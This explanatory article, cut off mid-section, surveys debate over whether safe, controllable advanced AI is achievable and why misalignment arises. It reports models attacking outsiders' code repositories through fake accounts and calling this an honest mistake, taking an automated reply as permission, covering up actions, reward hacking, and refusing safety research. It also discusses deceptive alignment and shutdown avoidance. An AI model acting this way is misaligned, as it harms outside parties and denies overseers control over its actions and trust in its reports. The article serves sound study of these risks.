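# Whether a safe, controllable advanced AI is achievable, and what knowledge it requires

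## What do "safe", "controllable" and "achievable" mean for an advanced AI?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. One of its basic questions is whether people can build a safe and controllable advanced AI, meaning a system that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Researchers ask the same about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some answer that nobody will ever build such a system, others that ordinary engineering will be enough. They disagree about how the technology will develop, but they also use "safe", "controllable" and "achievable" in different senses, so a person can consistently answer yes in one sense and no in another.

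### How developers make current models

The physicist Anthony Aguirre explains in the essay Keep the Future Human that an AI system learns to perform a task from data or experience, while a standard computer program is a list of instructions for performing it. Connor Leahy, founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, described how language models learn on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025). Developers show a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that turns an input into an output, the beginning of a text and have it guess the next word. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that later guesses improve. After trillions of guesses, the network can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then train it further to behave like a single assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

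Such ratings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Leahy relayed a story that Croatian users kept voting down ChatGPT's answers in Croatian until the model stopped using the language, which ended the bad ratings but left Croatian speakers without answers in their language. If the story is accurate, this is a small case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

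Leahy argues more broadly that this way of working separates capability from understanding. Engineers who don't understand aerodynamics build aircraft that crash, so in aviation the knowledge has to come first. AI developers can make a model more capable by using more data and computing power, without knowing how it reaches its answers. They also can't tell from inspecting the model how it will generalise, meaning how behaviour learned in training will carry over to situations that weren't in the training. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said on The Great Simplification (2026) that researchers can sometimes tell what one part of a network responds to, such as a face, but can't predict from this what the whole network will do.

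### Aligned and controllable

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it should serve intend, and misaligned otherwise. It is controllable if people can direct it, correct it and shut it down, whatever its goals. A system can have either property without the other. Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gave two human comparisons in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI* (2025). Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children do not control them. Employees may disagree with their chief executive about nearly everything and still follow orders.

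The host of the same episode, Spencer Greenberg, gave an example closer to present technology. Someone gives a language model access to their email and bank account, tells it to make money, and goes to sleep. By morning it has taken 20,000 actions. Aguirre sees two ways the owner could be content with the result. Either the system knew the owner's preferences in great detail, which is alignment, or the owner could watch, redirect and stop it in time, which is control. Reviewing the log the next morning would not count as either. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) similarly reserve "control" for what people do beforehand or in real time, and say that writers often confuse it with oversight. Aguirre adds that autonomy, the ability to keep acting without human input, directly conflicts with control. He expects that people will not be able to control a true superintelligence,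 and that their survival would then depend on its being aligned.

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) divides control into four kinds. His example is a passenger in a smart self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
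- Under aligned control it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom, and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control it waits for no command. It takes the passenger to the gym, because its model of the passenger predicts a benefit from a workout.

At each step, the car relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own judgement. Yampolskiy concludes that people must give up either control or safety, because a person in charge can issue contradictory or malicious orders, while a machine in charge leaves people with no say. The example does not quite establish this, because it shows how a car might interpret a first command but not what happens when the passenger objects to the rest stop and says "no, here". A car that always yields to the second command combines good judgement with human control. Such a car is called corrigible, meaning that it is disposed to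 accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating people.

A definition of alignment has to specify what the system should serve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of possible targets: people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. These can conflict. A car that takes its passenger to the gym when they meant to go elsewhere may serve their interests while ignoring their intentions. The definition must also specify whose intentions count, since a system that faithfully serves one person will sometimes act against others.

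Yampolskiy reproduces a formal definition by the researcher Gordon Worley that makes this dependence explicit. Let A be the AI system, H the human, X a set of choices, and U the value that each assigns to a choice. A is aligned with H over X if, for every pair of choices x and y in X,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

In words, whenever the human values y at least as much as x, so does the system. Changing H or X can change whether a system meets this condition. The condition is demanding because it covers every pair of choices, but a system that values all choices equally meets it. Such a system never disagrees with anyone and has no reason to do anything useful, so a definition of success must require more than alignment.

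Harm is also a poor test of alignment. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later did severe damage, a judge who looked only at consequences would have to call that system misaligned, even though it did what its users wanted given what anyone knew at the time. He therefore wants the target fixed in advance. By that standard, a system can be plainly misaligned regardless of the damage that follows. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, in which the agents registered that the attack was unintended and continued it.

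"Control" is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean control of the machine or control of one's own affairs. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that most writing on "loss of control" never defines what people stand to lose. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It comes in degrees, and one group can have it while another in the same situation has lost it. By this definition, people can lose control of their food supply when quite ordinary AI systems disrupt it, without any machine taking charge. The broader sense matters for policy, but the dispute over whether a safe advanced AI is achievable mostly concerns control of the machine.

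### What it would take to solve the problem

*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out a definition that doesn't require an AI to have perfect values. The definition starts from what he wants to avoid, which is an AI system "going rogue" by seeking power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. It might, for example, resist shutdown, misrepresent its motives or escape from the computers meant to contain it. Carlsmith worries that many kinds of system might go rogue because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as power, resources and self-preservation. In a full loss of control, rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet and people end up sidelined or dead.

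Carlsmith then names four conditions. Safety means that no such loss of control happens. Benefits means that people gain access to the main good things superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases, whether or not they choose to use it that way. Creation means that someone has built superintelligent agents. Elicitation means that people can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities. He calls the problem solved when all four hold, and he separates this from other ways of not failing:

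| Outcome | Loss of control? | Superintelligent agents built? | Main abilities safely usable? | Benefits available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Yes | Either | Either | Either |
| Avoided | No | No | Does not arise | Perhaps, by other means |
| Handled | No | Yes | No, or only for limited tasks | Perhaps, by other means |
| Solved | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Humanity is currently in the "avoided" row and does not have the benefits. "By other means" covers narrower AI systems or agents only somewhat better than people.

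Carlsmith's definition does not require complete alignment, by which he means near-perfect motives, or safety that lasts forever, or methods that would still work on the most powerful AI anyone could ever build. He reasons that once people have safe superintelligent help, they can use it on the harder problems, and if it fails, unaided people would hardly have done better. The whole plan therefore depends on the first such helpers being honest about what they find.

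He acknowledges that, under his modest standard, one developer could solve the problem while another developer's rogue system is already loose. He also does not count it as a loss of control when people voluntarily hand power to AI systems. Under the definition Chin and colleagues use, it would count once people could no longer set goals and reach them.

### An absolute guarantee or an acceptably low risk

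"Safe" can mean that a catastrophe cannot happen, or that its probability is low enough to accept. Yampolskiy demands the first, and says people would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however capable AI becomes. He rejects partial safety when human extinction is at stake. On the podcast The Great Simplification, he conceded that measures such as isolating a system from the internet make it safer, but only by gaining time.

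Passengers accept the second meaning of "safe" every time they board an aircraft. Extinction is different because nobody can learn from it and try again. Small risks also add up. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand every year, the chance of at least one over a century would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, so even a low yearly risk can be unacceptable. But failure is not inevitable in the long run if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If it began at one in a thousand and halved each year, the total over all future time would stay below 0.2%. Lasting safety depends on whether people can reduce the risk quickly enough as systems grow more capable.

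The two standards also require different evidence. A guarantee needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, and a proof that the system meets it. Some questions about whether a system meets a specification are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer them correctly for every case. A claim of low risk can rest on tests, layers of protection and experience, though tests are weaker evidence when a model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested. How much risk is acceptable is partly a political question. Leahy told The Great Simplification that he would find the risk far more acceptable morally if nearly everyone in the world had agreed to take it, and that polls show they have not.

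### Four senses of "achievable"

The weakest claim is that the laws of physics allow a safe advanced AI to exist. Leahy sees no fundamental barrier of this kind.

A stronger claim is that people could build a safe, controllable advanced AI with knowledge they can gain. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the problem at length, as saying that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years to work and no penalty for failing. Both conditions matter, and the second may matter more.

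An even stronger claim is that present methods suffice. These include training on human ratings and using scalable oversight, in which weaker supervisors, often helped by AI, judge the work of stronger systems. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this claim and told Clearer Thinking that the danger comes from building superhuman AI with anything like modern methods and the present level of understanding.

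Last, whether a safe design arrives before people need it depends partly on the pace of everyone else's work. Yudkowsky thought the problem was more likely to be solvable but not solved in time than to be unsolvable. Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, expected people to devote large resources to the problem once it became apparent. He put the chance of aligning AI with its operators' goals at about 90%, or 80% after accounting for other people's doubts.

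People who mix these senses can seem to contradict each other, or themselves. Yampolskiy's survey of opinion accurately quotes Yudkowsky both among those who think control is possible and among those who think it is impossible. Yudkowsky has explained that "impossible" can mean that someone has a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or merely "I can't see any way to do that", and that he always meant the latter. Leahy said in one interview that a safe system might take generations of the world's best mathematicians and philosophers, by which he meant flawless software that settles every moral and political problem in one attempt. About a minute later he said that people could solve alignment at least well enough, meaning with a result that most people would endorse.

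Differences in vocabulary explain only part of the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists in 9,182 pairings. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairings, and the differences came mainly from forecasts and from beliefs about cause and effect. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will grow and whether people can recover from failures, and sharing a vocabulary would not resolve that. The method may understate the role of definitions, since speakers left about 40% of their premises about definitions unstated and the models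 had to infer them.

There are four main positions. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can ever control a superintelligence and governments should ban it permanently. Leahy thinks a safe one is possible but very far off, so the urgent task is to buy time. LeCun thinks developers are on course, because gradual, iterative development and countermeasures can manage the catastrophic risks, which he believes others overstate. Großmann thinks the question is wrongly framed, because alignment is not something anyone can verify once and for all. Emmett Shear of the AI company Softmax also rejects the framing, but for a different reason. He argued on the a16z Show (in a conversation The Cognitive Revolution also carried as *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*) that steering a being that cannot steer back is slavery, and that the only good outcome is a being that cares about people.

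## Why might greater capability without safety work produce misaligned systems?

Most people who expect advanced AI to be misaligned by default rely on a version of the same argument. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a strong version, which holds that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would very likely be goal-directed and pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction. A more modest version is that misalignment becomes more likely and more harmful when developers make systems more capable without matching work on safety. This version has four premises.

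1. Capability does not fix goals. A highly capable system could have almost any goal.
2. Training optimises a proxy. Developers reward what they can measure, and hard optimisation can pull the measure away from what they want.
3. The goal a system learns may differ from the one its developers rewarded, even if they rewarded the right thing.
4. Many different goals call for the same means (instrumental convergence).

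Premises 1 to 3 concern whether a system ends up misaligned. Premise 4 concerns why a misaligned system might also escape people's control.

### Premise 1: capability does not fix goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and goals as independent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow takes Bostrom to mean that nothing in the nature of intelligence rules out any goal or makes one goal more likely than another. For example, a superintelligence's only goal could be to make paperclips. Stuart Armstrong, another early writer on AI risk, defended the thesis in a 2013 paper.

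Board games make the thesis plausible. A learning algorithm that trains a program to win will train it to lose just as skilfully if the developers reverse the sign of the reward. But the thesis only concerns what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect any particular training process to produce a bad goal. Gallow mentions two further doubts, which he sets aside for the sake of argument. A very intelligent system might have no desires at all, since most technology performs its tasks without wanting anything. And a system trained for a task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than something picked at random.

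A common reply to the whole argument is that more capable models also understand instructions better. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that existing systems already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, so we can't just assume that a superintelligence would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. This is a good answer to the worry that a machine will take its orders too literally. It is a weaker answer to the worry about motivation, since a confidence trickster also understands what the victim wants. Thorstad accepts that a system might understand morality and not be moved by it, but he asks for an argument that this will happen. Premises 2 and 3 are the main attempts to give one.

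### Premise 2: training optimises a proxy

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this happens. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply them to language models, whose answers people or other models rate:

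- Regressional: ratings contain noise, so picking the top-rated answer partly picks a lucky one.
- Extremal: longer answers are better within the usual range, but a system that maximises its rating may write answers far beyond that range.
- Causal: informative answers tend to be long, but padding does not make an answer informative.
- Adversarial: the system manipulates the rating on purpose.

Noise is the mildest of these mechanisms. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, quality still rises with the rating, but on average only half as fast. Quality falls only if another mechanism is at work or the noise doesn't follow a bell curve.

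A proxy can also leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world in which people value several attributes and limited resources force trade-offs between them. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. They leave out well-being, which is the hardest of the four to measure, and diversity.

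Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for an overall value of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement, overall value climbs to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy is then at 10 and can still rise, so the system keeps raising it. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero. The proxy and overall value are then both 14.1, so overall value is lower than at the start.

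Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed proxy that omits some of what people value eventually drives overall value below any given level. This holds if no amount of the attributes in the proxy can make up for unlimited losses in the omitted ones, and if the omitted attributes can fall far enough. People can end up better off if they revise the proxy at intervals, or if the reward refers to the whole state of the world, for example by penalising large side effects.

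Not every flaw in a proxy does harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes nine flawed proxies, four of them in a traffic simulation where the aim is short commutes and gentle acceleration. An agent whose proxy penalised acceleration too lightly still served that aim. The other three traffic proxies led to misalignment: one penalised lane changes too lightly, one rewarded speed instead of short commutes, and one measured only the traffic near a merge. In those three cases, performance on the true aim also dropped suddenly once agents passed some level of capability.

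Gao and colleagues measured how far developers can optimise a proxy before it stops helping. Human ratings are expensive, so they let one large reward model, a network that scores answers, stand in for people's true judgement. They used its verdicts to train smaller reward models, which served as the proxies. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so a larger n means harder optimisation. True reward followed the curve

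R(d) = d(a − bd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a sets how fast true reward rises at first, and b how fast errors in the proxy eat into the gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, chosen here for easy arithmetic, true reward peaks at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10.

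| Distance moved, d | Answers per question, n | True reward, R(d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3.2 | 60,000 | 2.2 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 10^44 | 0 |

The experiment stopped at 60,000 answers, so the last two rows only illustrate the formula. Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and later fall with the actual proxies, which had different constants. They chose the formula using at most 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself instead of choosing among its answers, gave a similar curve, with log d replacing d in the brackets.

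One of their results counts against a crude reading of premise 2, that a larger model exploits its proxy more. When they replaced the language model with one five times larger, true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true reward hardly changed. But they compared only two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, were better proxies and withstood more optimisation.

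The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. Larger models were again at no disadvantage, since smaller models relied more on answer length, a crude feature.

More feedback helps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people, and varied the amount of feedback. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the divergence, or d². Moving further than the feedback supports brings no extra gain and risks over-optimisation. By this rule, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons support takes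 about a trillion comparisons. A perfectly safe proxy is even harder to obtain. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and others that such a proxy must rank every way of behaving exactly as the true reward does, except in trivial cases.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that misalignment could worsen as systems overtake their supervisors. A Go program trained only against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. A supervisor of fixed ability resembles that opponent. A system weaker than its supervisor can win approval only through real skill, but once it is stronger, it can win more approval by exploiting the supervisor's blind spots.

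Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, apply this reasoning to the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed score for outcomes. They give a lower bound of D/p bits on how much the score must encode about people's preferences to keep the agent safe. D grows with the information needed to single out a safe outcome, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome. Random or simple behaviour is harmless in this model, because reaching an extreme outcome takes competence. In their example, a coding agent for an energy grid earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger most shutdowns and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass, which leaves the grid open to a catastrophic blackout.

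The size of the bound depends on quantities that nobody has measured. If p were one in a million and D were 2 bits, it would be 2 million bits, about the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues think that millions or billions of terabytes is more realistic. Their main theorem assumes that learning how people value one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but they argue that the bound stays large when an agent can generalise within groups of similar outcomes. They also prove that even a proxy that contains little information can do good if developers limit how hard the agent optimises.

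*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that any error in matching people's values, however small, leaves room for a proxy that leads to catastrophe. But the proof uses a contrived proxy, and the paper also concludes that natural proxies should mostly turn out well if they match people's values closely enough on the cases developers check.

### Premise 3: the goal learned may differ from the goal rewarded

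Even if developers rewarded exactly what they wanted, the system could learn something else, because training can only correct behaviour in the situations it includes. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was specified correctly, but going right had earned the same reward as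 reaching the coin throughout training, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

In a second game, agents needed keys to open chests but were rewarded only for opening the chests. The researchers trained them on levels where keys were scarce, then moved them to levels where keys were plentiful. There, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, treating keys as a goal in themselves even though the extra ones were useless.

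Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for such failures. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not later. They consider both conditions common in realistic tasks, but meeting both does not guarantee failure, since the outcome also depends on which goal is easier for the algorithm to learn.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards and came to pursue the coin. But these researchers knew to vary the coin's position, whereas developers of a general-purpose system would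 have to guess which of the many regularities in its training data it has learned to follow.

Some people expect greater capability to solve this problem too. Irving told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind. Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer suggested that a much more capable model would see that the rule against racist remarks covers poems. Irving thinks that better models probably do generalise better, but that developers rely on this too heavily. A more capable agent in CoinRun would still have had no evidence about which of the two goals its developers meant. Language models have more evidence of what developers intend, because their training text contains a lot about what people mean, but whether good behaviour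 carries over to superintelligence is disputed.

Misalignment of this kind at least shows itself when circumstances change. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a version that might stay hidden, deceptive alignment, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Their theory separates the function that training rewards from whatever function the system has learned to optimise internally. Suppose the two differ, and that the system

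- has an internal goal that reaches beyond the current round of training,
- understands what its developers reward and that training will change it if it falls short, and
- expects the threat of change to end at some point, for instance after release.

Such a system would have a reason to behave well for now, because good behaviour protects its internal goal. Its scores would match those of an aligned system. All three conditions require fairly advanced abilities, so the danger the theory describes would appear only as systems become more capable.

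The theory shows how training could produce deception, but not that it will. If a system acquires the intended goal before it understands its situation, it has no conflicting goal to conceal. Thorstad notes that some philosophers doubt whether AI systems will learn to optimise any internal function. Experiments on current language models are needed to determine how often real models behave deceptively.

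### Premise 4: many goals call for the same means

Bostrom lists five intermediate goals that would serve most final goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this pattern, called instrumental convergence, is in a sense just planning. Planning means finding intermediate goals that serve a final one, and developers work hard to train their models to do this.

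In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of part of the thesis. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions to move between a finite number of states and a reward function assigns a number to each state. They define a state's power as, roughly, the best reward the agent could get from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3.

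The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or go on to settle in state A or state B, and cares about its average reward in the long run. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and avoiding it is better in the other four. With 999 alternatives to shutdown, accepting it would be best in only one arrangement out of 1,000. More generally, Turner and colleagues show that when one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. They conclude that in many environments optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

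"Tend" here means "for most possible reward functions", but developers do not pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good one. Their theorem covers optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, while learned behaviour is rarely optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to nearly optimal behaviour. The theorem is also about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at other people's expense.

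Gallow also starts from unknown goals but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Between any two options, her desires are equally likely to favour either. With three or more, she is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or give her more choices later. These biases can be small. In one illustration with three options, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

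The disagreement is partly about what an agent can care about. In Turner and colleagues' model, rewards depend only on the states the agent visits. Gallow's hypothetical agent, Sia, may also care about how she gets there. If she loves calculating digits of π, she may not want to take time off to seize more computers. Gallow adds that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one.

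Deceptive alignment depends on an AI trying to keep its present goals, and philosophers also disagree about whether rationality favours doing so. Gallow finds some bias towards keeping them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require it, because an agent that drops a goal is not neglecting any goal it still has.

The most serious objection is that an AI system might not seek power strongly enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Anyone arguing that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much that nothing else they valued would hold them back. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about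 countries, which seek power without obliterating every competitor. The scale of the goal also matters. In Gallow's example, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who could choose a safer reward function. Premises 2 and 3 partly answer this by giving reasons why a carefully chosen reward may not produce the intended goal. But they do not imply that the resulting goals would be random. Training that mostly works would leave a system with goals close to the intended ones, and a count over all possible reward functions is little help in predicting how such a system would behave. Premise 4 therefore adds most to the argument when training has gone badly wrong, or when a small error affects something important, such as whether the system accepts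 shutdown.

### What the argument establishes

Misalignment becomes more likely when developers optimise a system heavily for a fixed proxy that leaves out things people value, or when several different goals would have earned the same rewards in training. Misalignment threatens human control if the system also plans far ahead to pursue a large-scale goal and has no strong values that compete with it.

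Greater capability alone does not create all of these conditions, and developers can change several of them by revising the proxy, strengthening the supervisor, varying the training or limiting the optimisation. Each of these changes is safety work, so the claim that capability without safety work tends to produce misaligned systems is much better supported than the claim that capability does so whatever developers do. MIRI's stronger conclusion also requires that such remedies will fail on systems more capable than their supervisors, and that people will not survive the first serious failure.

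## Have AI systems become better or worse aligned as they have grown more capable?

An AI system can become worse aligned by misbehaving more often, by doing more damage when it misbehaves, or by becoming harder to catch. Since 2025, newer models have misbehaved less often than their predecessors on several tests, but the worst incidents have grown more serious and the tests have become less reliable.

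### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a routine evaluation of hacking ability. It asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To see what the models could do at their best, the testers left the internet connection on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of the 122 runs a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise.

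The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. When permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that the target network used software from a public code repository, and it tried to insert malicious code into one owned by a real developer with no connection to the test. It created fake accounts to press for approval of the change. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake and tried again, as the technology site XenoSpectrum recounts in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A human reviewer refused the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

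Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The test was partly to blame, because in some runs the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution, and near-impossible tasks probably make models more likely to use forbidden methods. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

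### How often models misbehave

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether this was an isolated case. Each model received a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the internet, so the tested model could not reach a real person. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

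| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The rate rose with each new OpenAI model. For Anthropic's models, it rose steeply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in later models.

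The models' written reasoning helps to explain the rise. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not carry out an attack, the main reason given was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore partly due to a lack of skill. A more capable model with the same dispositions would overcome more of these obstacles and attack more often. For the other five models, the reason given was usually that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

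Clear instructions greatly reduced misbehavior. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) added one line to the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Unsanctioned actions against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

With the original instructions, Astra asked its operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs on those ten scenarios. It always received the same automatic reply, telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was automated. Its predecessors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, never asked, so Astra behaved better in this one respect, although it attacked more often.

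Other tests show improvement. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with their models), lists failure rates on a test of destructive actions in live computer systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2%, and Claude Mythos Preview less than 1%. Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview, so a low rate on this test did not rule out the behaviour UK AISI saw in July.

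In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to take part in such research.

Serious incidents also appear to be rare in the records that developers keep. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from testing and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and no others as severe. A rate of four in 481 million would make the models look safer than the evidence supports, because in most transcripts the model probably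 had no internet connection and no chance to attack anyone.

The evaluation organisation METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder. These included attempts to cover up what the agents had done. The incidents took place at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so such conduct is not limited to one developer. The count does not show whether the rate is rising, because companies are also giving agents far more work. If a model's failure rate falls to a tenth while people give it twenty times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles.

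### How much damage misbehaviour can do

An agent with access to computers can do much more harm by breaking a rule than a chatbot, which usually produces a bad answer. The clearest example so far is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

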